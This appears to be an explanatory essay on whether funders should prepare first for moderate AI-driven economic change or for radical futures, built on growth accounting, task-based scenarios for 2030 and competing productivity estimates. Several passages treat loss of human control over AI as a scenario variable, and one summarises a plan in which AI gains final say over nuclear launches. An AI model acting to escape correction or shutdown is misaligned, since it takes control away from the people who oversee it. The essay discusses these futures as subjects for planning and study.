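# Should preparing for moderate AI-driven economic change come before preparing for radical futures?

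## The choice and the terms it needs

Economists, AI researchers and officials disagree about how far artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy. Some expect a moderate path, in which AI markedly changes growth, jobs and incomes, but existing institutions keep working and people stay in control. Others expect a radical future that breaks with economic history. It could include output growing many times faster than ever before, machines far more capable than people, loss of human control, or societies of digital minds. Preparing for either future takes research time, money and official attention, so spending more of these on one leaves less for the other.

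A foundation with $20 million to spend over five years might receive two proposals, each of which could use the whole sum. An economic programme would study which workers lose income under fast automation, whether retraining gets them back into jobs, and what a treasury can tax if pay shrinks. A radical-futures programme would study machines that escape human control or end wage labour altogether.

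Supporters of the economic programme say that moderate change is the most likely course, that it is close or already under way, and that few people have analysed it carefully. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch similarly objects that superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can) get outsized attention while existing models need governing. It takes long-term risks seriously and rejects only the exclusive focus on AGI. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, warned in late 2024 that understanding of AI's economic effects was falling behind the technology, and listed sixteen questions for economists. This only partly supports the programme's claim about the lack of analysis, because the paper concerns AI whose effects match or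 exceed those of the industrial revolution. The ignorance it describes therefore covers radical futures at least as much as moderate ones.

The case for preparing for radical futures first rests on the stakes. If people permanently lost control of AI, the loss would fall on everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later, and if AI brought lasting abundance, the gain would spread as widely. A badly handled wave of layoffs would do less harm, and societies have recovered from such waves before. Radical futures could therefore deserve the money even if they are less likely. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* examines a version of this position, on which AGI matters most and everything else is a distraction, and treats it as a bet that depends on further beliefs. These include the belief that progress will be so quick that AI changes little in the world until extremely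 advanced agents arrive, and the belief that the people making the bet are unusually well placed to help if that happens. A foundation that doubts both has less reason to put radical futures ahead of nearer changes.

Some advocates of putting radical futures first don't need the argument from stakes, because they deny that the moderate path is a real possibility once AI becomes powerful enough. Writing for animal advocates, Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, recognises only two plausible futures: either AI progress slows down, through a natural barrier or a deliberate halt, or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. He thinks that even AI that somehow stopped at the level of a 99th-percentile human would push unemployment close to 100 percent. A reader can reject this claim about likelihood and still put radical futures first because of the harm or good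 they would bring. The claim is also more compatible with the economic programme than it seems. If progress stopped tomorrow, firms would still spend years learning to use the systems they have, which would be one form of the moderate path.

### A label from software testing

Software testers call a program run in which nothing fails the "happy path". In a function that checks credit card numbers, the happy path is a valid number, which raises no error and lets the payment go through. The term also suits the moderate path, where institutions still work, so tax offices collect taxes, courts enforce contracts, and voters can replace a government. It doesn't imply that people will like the outcome, just as a valid card number doesn't guarantee that the customer will like the purchase. A tester also learns little from a successful run about how the program will handle bad input, and seeing institutions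 work under moderate change would similarly reveal little about how they would handle radical change.

When people apply the software term "happy path" to the economy, they can easily answer three questions at once: how large the change will be, how soon it will come, and whether it will be good.

The size of an economic change does not determine how good it is for people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a theoretical model to examine several futures without new policies. In one, AI raises output considerably, but scarce human thinking still limits the total. Inequality rises during the transition, perhaps for a long time, before falling back towards its old level. This future is moderate, but a worker who spends her career in the transition may never see the recovery. When human thinking stops being essential in the model, growth accelerates, but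 the result is worse for humans because AI takes a rising share of the economy and people do not enjoy the proceeds. These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions about what machines can replace, but they are enough to show that a moderate future is not necessarily painless.

Radical change could also go well. The bloggers Rudolf and Florence describe a world in which AI cures diseases, gives everyone an expert adviser and makes basic goods so cheap that people choose their work for its own sake. They add that politics and conflict could spoil such a world even if the technology worked. The growth economist Chad Jones also considers the economic outlook separately from the risks of superintelligence. In a podcast interview summarised by Stanford GSB (2026), he was fairly relaxed about jobs, because most contain parts that are hard to automate, and hopeful about the near-term economy.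 But he said of superintelligence that "maybe it doesn't end well".

Timing needs to be considered separately because speed can turn a small change into a crisis. An economy that loses 6 percent of its jobs over twenty years loses 0.3 percent a year, and retirements and ordinary job moves can absorb much of that. The same loss in two years would overwhelm employment offices. Timing also affects how long research stays useful. Dickens grants that some plans for helping charities use AI are reasonable, but he thinks they will be useful only for a limited time because he expects AGI soon. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect social change to be slow at first and then sudden. If they are right, a radical future may follow a period of moderate change, and the foundation would be choosing which period to prepare for.

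### What "first" can mean

People who argue over which future to prepare for first often have different decisions in mind. A researcher decides what to study first. The best candidate is a question that can be answered in time and whose answer could change a later choice, and studying it may cost very little. A funder decides where most of the money goes, which depends on how much good an extra million does. An enormous problem can be a poor use of funds if nobody knows what to buy. A government decides what to act on first, and has to consider its legal powers and how long each measure takes to put in place. A parliament can extend unemployment benefit in weeks, while a new way of taxing capital may take years.

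The answers can differ without contradiction. Our foundation might first spend $300,000 studying whether groups working on loss of control could use more money. If the study found too few people to hire, the foundation might put most of the remaining budget into the economic programme. It might still advise ministers to start with emergency powers over dangerous systems, since those take longest to legislate.

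The comments under Dickens's essay show how much of a disagreement can disappear when the decisions are considered separately. One commenter, JamesÖz, agreed that advocates underrate how strange the future may be, but doubted that this should shift many resources. If AI companies replaced governments, he asked, what could an animal charity do about it now? He concluded that advocates can make most of their difference in the less strange futures. Yet he endorsed research into strategy and a flexible capacity to respond, which is close to what Dickens had recommended, and Dickens said he had not meant to argue against traditional advocacy. They roughly agreed on what to study and differed on where most of the effort should go. Another commenter, Chris Leong, pointed out that a future can be profoundly strange without changing the best present action, which both sides tend to overlook.

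The same sorting helps with the claims above. AlgorithmWatch mostly addresses what governments should regulate now, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues mostly address what economists should study. Neither claim settles who should get the most funding.

### Measuring an economy and comparing gambles

Growth is the rise in what an economy produces, after inflation. If output goes from 100 to 102 in a year, growth is 2 percent, and at that pace output doubles in about 35 years. At 30 percent a year, a common threshold for "explosive growth", it doubles in under three years. Growth measures output and is only a rough guide to welfare. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which reviews growth estimates from modest to explosive, repeats the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that cost savings are not the same as welfare gains.

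The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as landlords and shareholders. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, gives about 60 percent as the historical figure. If AI raised an economy's income from 100 to 150 while the labour share fell from 60 to 40 percent, workers would receive 60 both before and after. The economy would have grown by half, but none of the increase would have reached workers as wages, so we can tell little about who gains from a forecast of growth alone.

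Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists usually estimate its growth by subtracting from output growth the part that extra labour and capital can explain, with each input weighted by its share of income.

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 4 percent, capital by 5 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, with a labour share of 0.6 and a capital share of 0.4. The inputs account for 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 points of output growth, and growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the remaining 1.4. An AI boom in data centres adds to capital, so output can rise quickly for some years even if firms get no better at turning their inputs into goods.

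Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through firms and households. Suppose that a program saves a tenth of working time wherever a firm adopts it, and that all firms are the same size. If a fifth of firms use it, the economy saves 2 percent of its working time, and if three fifths use it, the economy saves 6 percent, even though the program has not improved. Real adoption is harder to count, because a firm can use a tool without changing how it works. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of graduates of a Goldman Sachs business course in which 86 percent used AI and only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Such graduates are hardly typical business owners, but the survey shows how far use can exceed full integration.

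Advocates of preparing for radical futures rely most on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the foundation gives a moderate path a 70 percent chance and thinks the economic programme would do 10 units of good there. That programme's expected value is 7. Suppose it also gives a radical future a 10 percent chance and thinks the other programme would do 100 units of good there. The other programme's expected value is 10, so it ranks higher even though the future it prepares for is less likely. If the estimate of 100 were halved, that expected value would fall to 5 and the economic programme would rank higher.

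The numbers are invented, but they show where the argument is weakest. The calculation should count only the improvement the programme would bring about, which may be a tiny part of everything at stake. JamesÖz in effect objects that this improvement is close to zero in very strange worlds. Dickens answers that small improvements can be worth funding, because even if a well-aligned superintelligence already had a 90 percent chance of caring about animals, raising that to 91 percent might justify the cost. There is a separate dispute over whether the method can still guide decisions when the probability is tiny and the value is astronomical.

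### Where AI stood in late 2026

By November 2026 AI agents could finish some research tasks that take a person several hours, but their success varied by task. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours unaided, up from 23 percent in March, according to the company's own figures, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of models and 25 percent at writing code to run models for users. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also found uneven abilities. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress on abilities useful for AI research, yet METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them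 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, a finding quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can't fully check METR's wider assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Firms were slower to change. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from US Census Bureau surveys up to early October that 40.7 percent of businesses with 250 or more employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, against 21 to 34 percent in the smaller size classes. *Firm Data on AI*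 (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries about the past three years, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms.

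## Describing the futures in numbers

Nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI at their own firms. This could mean that AI will remain a small technology, or that the economy is in the early months of an upheaval. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in US data, where AI use has grown rapidly but its effects on the labour market have stayed muted.

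The words "moderate" and "radical" don't help much here, because people apply them to different economies. One adviser to our foundation might call 5 percent growth radical because it is more than double the usual pace. Another might call 15 percent growth moderate because courts and parliaments would still be working. These advisers would give different probabilities for a radical future even if they expected the same economy.

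Each future should be described precisely enough that people could later check whether it had arrived. This requires a date, among other things. A treasury would have a few budgets in which to prepare for 15 percent growth in 2030, but decades to prepare for the same growth in 2050. Whether officials can distinguish between futures also depends on the date. Almost all the divergence between the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues comes after 2027, so an official who checked in 2027 could hardly tell them apart.

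Growth, the labour share and unemployment show how much an economy produces, who receives it and who is out of work. The share of work that AI performs describes the cause of changes in these figures. Control is a separate variable that covers whether people can still correct or switch off the most capable systems, and who makes the final decision on the use of force. No statistical office measures control, but a yes or no at a fixed date is enough to distinguish one future from another.

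Scenarios should separate assumptions about what AI can do from assumptions about how widely people use it. Suppose AI could do 60 percent of an economy's tasks and firms used it for a fifth of that work. AI would then do 12 percent of all work. The share would be the same in a second economy where AI could do 30 percent of tasks and firms used it for two fifths of them. The two economies might look identical in that year's statistics. But if AI research then stopped, wider use could still raise AI's share of work to 60 percent in the first economy and only 30 percent in the second.

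Finally, the scenarios should not overlap, so that any outcome fits only one. The two that Governor Michael Barr described in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2025) do overlap. In one, adoption is incremental and AI mostly helps people with their present work, but productivity gains are still large. In the other, AI brings profound change and extends human capabilities. He did not say where one ends and the other begins, so a year of 5 percent growth could count as evidence for either.

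### From automated tasks to output, pay and jobs

Korinek and colleagues follow most of this procedure for the United States up to the start of 2030. Their model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each contract review is one instance of that task. Firms give each instance to a worker or to capital (machines, software and computing power), whichever costs less. AI directly affects only the tasks of cognitive workers, those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, who hold 62.4 percent of US jobs. It affects all other workers, such as electricians and cleaners, indirectly.

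The gain in productivity comes from multiplying four numbers:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks' instances done with AI × cost saving per instance

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent by 2030. The saving of 0.45 is in logarithms, which means a worker or machine does about 57 percent more work. GDP rises by much more than 3 percent because automated work needs capital and investors supply it. The capital stock becomes almost 14 percent larger than it would be without AI. Since capital earns a little over 40 percent of income in this scenario, the extra capital adds roughly five percentage points to the rise in GDP.

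Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks complement each other. When AI makes one kind of work cheap, firms buy somewhat more of it, but they still need the rest. The tasks people still do become weak links, which limit total output and take a growing share of spending. This pushes the labour share up, while the transfer of tasks to machines pushes it down.

Whether the average worker gains depends heavily on how readily investors supply capital. If they supplied any amount at the usual return, the average wage in the middle scenario would end 5.6 percent above its path without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors need a higher return to supply more, so the return on capital rises and the average wage ends only 2.1 percent above that path. If investors were a third as responsive to returns, the wage would end 1.6 percent below it, although GDP would still be 6.4 percent higher.

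AI speeds up innovation only slightly in this model. Research receives a fixed share of GDP, so a 5 percent larger economy has a 5 percent larger research budget, which would raise yearly TFP growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent. Even in the most extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger by 2030. This is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the model leaves out the loop that would cause one. New ideas in it make people more productive but do not automate anything. Korinek and colleagues set AI's gains by hand and describe their innovation effects as probably a lower bound.

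Unemployment comes from two delays. Pay in cognitive jobs closes only half the gap to its market level each year, so firms lay off people they would have kept at lower pay. Those people then take time to find work in fields where they have little experience. In normal times, a job search outside one's own group of occupations is only an estimated 17 percent as effective as a search within it.

How quickly pay falls determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose wages or jobs. In the extreme scenario, fully flexible pay would leave only 2.6 percent of them unemployed, but their wages would end up 42 percent lower than without AI. With very rigid pay, their wages would end up 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed.

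### Three scenarios for 2030

The starting values come from data. The Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households, supplies the sizes of the two groups and the rates at which people lose and find jobs. Records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, suggest that AI affected 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026. Census Bureau surveys found 18 percent of firms using AI in late 2025, but those firms use it for few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues assume that AI handles only a tenth of the task instances it could handle. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and they attach no probabilities to them.

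| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| AI work that is automated outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | |
| GDP against the path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
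| GDP growth over the past year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, the economy gains ten extra months' worth of ordinary growth over four years. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7 percent that the United States reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Labour's share of income falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

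In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. Cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their combined pay, and other workers gain a similar amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a yearly transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare together, could cover the cognitive workers' loss and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They know of no transfer that large made in response to a new technology.

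The three scenarios change both AI and the job market. From one scenario to the next, AI gets faster and more capable, automates more, and creates fewer new tasks. Displaced workers also find it harder to switch occupations, although growing occupations advertise vacancies faster, which helps. The table doesn't show how much of the 17.9 percent unemployment comes from powerful AI and how much from the assumptions about job-hunting.

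A variant in the paper's footnotes partly separates them. It keeps AI's progress at the substantial level, takes the extreme settings for automation, new tasks and job-hunting, and makes capital scarce. GDP ends 7.2 percent above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario, but labour income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP. Protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. This may be the paper's most useful result for the economic programme, because it shows that unremarkable growth can hide a distribution problem that is proportionally harder to fix than the one in the extreme scenario.

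Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out much of what worries people about radical futures, including catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles and financial crashes. It also leaves out robots, which is largely why it stops at 2030. In the model, layoffs do not reduce demand for what others produce, and everyone within a group earns the same wage. The model has no setting for control over AI, so even in the extreme scenario, with 15 percent growth, firms keep hiring and paying people.

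The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper, whose authors include Anthropic staff. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page lists Jones, the growth economist quoted earlier on superintelligence, as a Stanford professor on leave at Anthropic. A developer has reasons to make its product look powerful and to make job losses look manageable, so it's hard to say which way any bias would run. The reliance on Claude data is a more specific weakness, because Claude's users may not resemble users of other systems. In its favour, the paper lists all its settings and comes with an online tool for changing them.

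### What US adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also wanted to know which scenario the public expects. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for them in August 2026. Respondents said when they expected AI to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how much people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The researchers turned each answer into a setting of the model.

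The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. Displaced workers would need about eight months to find a new job, compared with three in normal times. For the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030, the model gives a median result of GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very near the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

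The GDP forecast, however, came from the model, not from the survey's respondents, and the model used the substantial scenario's values wherever the survey had no question. The wording of the question about capability matters even more. The median cognitive worker's answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, the same group gave a median of 27 percent. If the model used the lower figure, AI would affect about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

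### Scenarios from the Federal Reserve and Plan A

The US Federal Reserve has started similar work. In *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*, a speech to a conference on productivity and jobs on 16 November 2026, Kevin Warsh set out three scenarios that Fed staff had begun to model. In the best, CNA's *Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'* reports, workers and owners of capital share the gains, growth remains above its long-run average and the country stays close to full employment. IANS's *US Federal Reserve Chairman warns artificial intelligence boom could displace workers* describes the other two. In one, growth is also above average, but automation raises unemployment. In the other, AI falls short of investors' expectations, share prices fall and the economy slows, then recovers without the productivity gains.

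Warsh called these scenarios illustrations, not forecasts, and press accounts of the speech give no growth rate, unemployment rate or date for any of them. Without such figures, an official preparing for the Fed's displacement scenario would not know how much growth or unemployment to expect. Korinek and colleagues' substantial and extreme scenarios both fit it, since both combine above-average growth with raised unemployment. But the substantial scenario has 5.4 percent growth and 4.6 percent unemployment, while the extreme one has 15.4 percent growth and 11.9 percent unemployment.

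The Fed's third scenario fills a gap, because Korinek and colleagues' scenarios include no financial markets that could crash. A crash could put people out of work even if AI turned out to be weak. According to Associated Press' *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026), Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centre construction for faster price rises. The two sets of scenarios are not wholly independent, since Jones is one of three outsiders leading the Fed task force for which the conference was held.

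In July 2026, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project released Plan A, which describes a radical future that goes well. They offer it as a goal, showing what could happen if the United States made only good choices while other countries behaved as they normally would. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

In the plan, the United States and China agree to track AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. They raise the permitted level of AI together and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people. These systems can soon do most white-collar jobs. GDP grows at double-digit and even triple-digit rates each year, and each citizen receives an annual dividend worth $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Around 2040, once researchers are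 confident that AI shares human aims, governments give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to run everyday policy.

Plan A deals directly with control, which the economists leave out. Its economic figures are hard to compare with theirs because the dividend rises with the supply of computing power, and Alexander's account includes no labour share or unemployment rate. The figures also cover different years, since the economists' results are for the start of 2030 and the dividend begins in 2033. An economy could match the substantial scenario in 2030 and still be on Plan A's course in 2035, so comparing the two at a fixed date avoids the mistake of treating them as rivals. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong and the plan hardly matters.

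| Scenarios | Period | What they measure | What they omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues: modest, substantial, extreme | To the start of 2030 | Growth, labour share, wages, unemployment, AI's share of work | Control, catastrophe, politics, crashes, robots |
| Fed, as IANS reports them: shared gains, displacement, disappointment | No date | Direction of growth and employment, fall in share prices | Figures, AI's share of work, inflation |
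| Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it | To 2040 | Growth, citizen's dividend, limits on AI, who holds control | Labour share, unemployment rate, futures in which the United States chooses badly |

### Where moderate change ends

None of these authors says where moderate change stops. The definition of the moderate path requires that institutions keep working and that people stay in control, and a funder needs some measurable stand-in for both. For the United States at the start of 2030, a future could count as radical if any one of these is true:

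- output has grown by 10 percent or more over the past year;
- the labour share is below 50 percent;
- people can no longer correct or switch off the most capable AI systems, or those systems have the final say over armed force.

A future that meets none of these tests is moderate if AI has added at least one percentage point to yearly growth or taken at least two points off the labour share, and slight if the changes are smaller. The modest scenario is therefore slight, the substantial one moderate and the extreme one radical. The Fed's disappointment scenario is also slight, since it ends in an ordinary recession, for which governments already have tools.

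Annual growth of 10 percent is about twice the rate of 1999 and would double an economy in roughly seven years. China grew around 10 percent a year for decades while catching up with richer countries, so that rate would be radical only for an economy already among the richest. If labour's share of income fell below 50 percent, most income would no longer reach people as pay, which would strain any state that relies on taxing wages.

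The tests deliberately leave out unemployment because it is a poor way to tell the futures apart. A stock-market crash could push it above 10 percent without powerful AI, and in the extreme scenario, fully flexible pay could hold it near 3 percent while wages for cognitive work collapsed. Unemployment still belongs in the description of every future as a measure of harm.

These thresholds are choices, and other defensible choices would classify some futures differently. With a growth threshold of 10 percent, about a quarter of the economies that Korinek and colleagues derived from their survey count as radical on growth. With a threshold of 5 percent, more than half do, including the median one. With a growth threshold of 30 percent and a labour-share threshold of 45 percent, the extreme scenario would count as moderate, even though nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed.

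Moving the boundary should not change where the foundation's money goes, though it easily can by mistake. In the earlier example, the economic programme was worth 7 units of good and the radical-futures programme was worth 10, from a 10 percent chance of doing 100. Suppose the foundation lowers the growth threshold, and futures with a combined chance of 30 percent move from moderate to radical. If it multiplies the new 40 percent chance of a radical future by 100, the radical-futures programme seems to be worth 40. But the reclassified futures are only fast-growing economies, where research on loss of control might do 1 unit of good, so the correct sum is 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 1 = 10.3. The economic programme is still worth 7, because relabelling those futures does not change how much good it does in them.

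## Checking how well moderate change is understood

An official can use thresholds for growth and the labour share to know what to watch for, but not which figures to expect. A treasury can plan for the moderate path only if economists understand it well. This means that economists who start from the same facts reach similar answers, that their forecasts match what happens later, and that their answers are precise enough to help an official choose between measures. Supporters of the economic programme think present knowledge falls well short of this. If they are wrong, our foundation would be paying for answers that already exist.

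### One formula, two estimates of growth

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) gives the best-known low estimate. He assumes that AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, so the gain to the whole economy is the share of its tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. For example, a 10 percent saving on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy raises total factor productivity by 0.5 percent. This rule, a version of Hulten's theorem, works well for small changes but less well for large ones.

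The share of tasks and the average saving are themselves products, so the full calculation has four inputs:

TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI pays for itself × saving in labour cost × labour share

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel retrace the calculation from the studies behind it and get 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070, or 0.7 percent over a decade. Acemoglu's April 2024 draft had 0.71 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and the later version has about 0.66 percent. If AI still affects 4.6 percent of tasks (0.199 × 0.23), the later figure implies an average cost saving of 14.4 percent, compared with 15.4 percent in the draft.

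The inputs are less certain than they look. The 19.9 percent covers tasks that a language model could make much quicker. The 23 percent comes from a study of where computer vision would cost less than the labour it replaced, at the prices of the time. Acemoglu applies that share to other kinds of AI and keeps it constant for ten years. The 27 percent matches the average of a 40 percent gain among analysts and a 14 percent gain among customer service workers. Aghion and Bunel point out that the customer service gain reached about 25 percent within months, but using that figure would raise the ten-year total only to 0.85 percent. Acemoglu thinks his total may be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and he expects smaller gains where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

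Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and change three of its inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays for itself | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

In proportional terms, exposure explains about half of the gap, profitability a third and the labour saving the rest. The exposure figure also has the weakest support. It comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require rather than their tasks, and gave no share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume the GDP share would be similar. With Acemoglu's exposure figure and their other inputs, their estimate would have been 0.23 percentage points a year instead of 0.68.

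They have the better case on profitability, because a forecast that holds prices still for a decade is hard to defend. The cost of computing had been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that rate AI would pay for itself on about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. Their estimate of the labour saving is larger because they include an experiment in which programmers' productivity rose by 55.8 percent. Acemoglu had left it out because it tested one narrowly defined task.

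Aghion and Bunel also tried a historical method. Electricity raised Europe's yearly productivity growth from 1.8 to 3.1 percent in the 1920s, and information technology raised US growth from 1.4 to 2.2 percent around 2000. If AI matched these waves, it would add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year. Together with the 0.68 from the formula, this suggests a gain of very roughly 1 point a year. But the historical method assumes that AI will raise growth about as much as those technologies did, so it can't test that assumption.

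Other estimates do not close the gap. *AI Economics* (2026), which gives Acemoglu's own figure as 0.06 points a year, describes an estimate by Anthropic that combines his framework with records of Claude's use and arrives at 0.7 to 1.8 points. The economist Jonathan Haskel bases his estimate on past investment in software, data and other intangible assets. MS2Discovery, which hosted a talk by him, gives his central estimate as up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

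For a treasury that collects a quarter of output in tax, the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's is worth about 1.5 percent of GDP in revenue in the tenth year. That revenue could pay for a large retraining programme, but a budget that counted on it could fall short if the lower estimate is right. The record can't yet show which estimate is right, because they differ by only 0.6 points a year and productivity growth often varies by more than that between ordinary years.

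### Assuming that AI stands still

In September 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham criticised both estimates for modelling only diffusion and assuming that AI stops improving. He also objected that economists have no standard model of AI's effect on growth. Without one, a reader comparing the estimates of 0.07 and 0.68 may not notice that both leave out future improvements in AI.

The criticism fits Acemoglu well and Aghion and Bunel slightly less well. Aghion and Bunel let AI become cheaper but not more capable, since their labour savings come from experiments with early tools. They also acknowledge that they leave out AI's contribution to new ideas, which could raise growth permanently. In their main calculation, the boost to growth ends once the whole economy has adopted AI.

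Whether the boost ends depends on what sort of invention AI is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread, and growth then returned to its old rate. The dynamo kept improving and led to further inventions, such as the reorganised factory. The microscope made research more productive. Acemoglu treats AI like the light bulb in his calculation. If AI is more like the microscope, his estimate of the gains from AI's spread could be right and still be a poor forecast of growth.

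### Why free tasks add so little

Better AI may still add little to total output because of weak links, the tasks that it can't do. Economists often describe their effect with a constant-elasticity formula:

Output = [ Σ aᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, aᵢ is its importance, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. The formula is simplest when σ is 0.5:

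1 ÷ output = Σ (aᵢ ÷ Yᵢ)

Suppose an economy has two equally important halves, each doing 1 unit of work. Then 1 ÷ output = 0.5 + 0.5, so output is 1. If machines make the first half free and unlimited, its term falls to zero, leaving 0.5, and output only doubles to 2. If they do the same for a fifth of tasks, 0.8 remains and output rises by a quarter, to 1.25.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general result. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become free while people do the same amount of everything else, output grows by this factor:

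(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table applies it to several shares of GDP. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that all work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up roughly a third.

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| 20% | +10% | +25% | +95% |
| 33% (cognitive work) | +19% | +50% | +238% |
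| 50% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

So the answer depends heavily on σ, and nobody has measured it directly for tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that σ for tasks must be lower still. They also point out that a chip holds 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Weak links would produce this result, because the more computing an economy has, the less each extra unit is worth. This pattern may be changing. In his interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel observed that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, although better chips had come out since.

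The figures in the table also hold only if people stay at their old tasks. In the two-halves economy, suppose the workers from the free half all move to the other half and do that work equally well. Twice as much of the remaining work then gets done, and output rises to 4 instead of 2. If a fifth of tasks become free, the gain is 56 percent instead of 25. How fast people can change occupation therefore affects growth as well as the welfare of those who lose their jobs.

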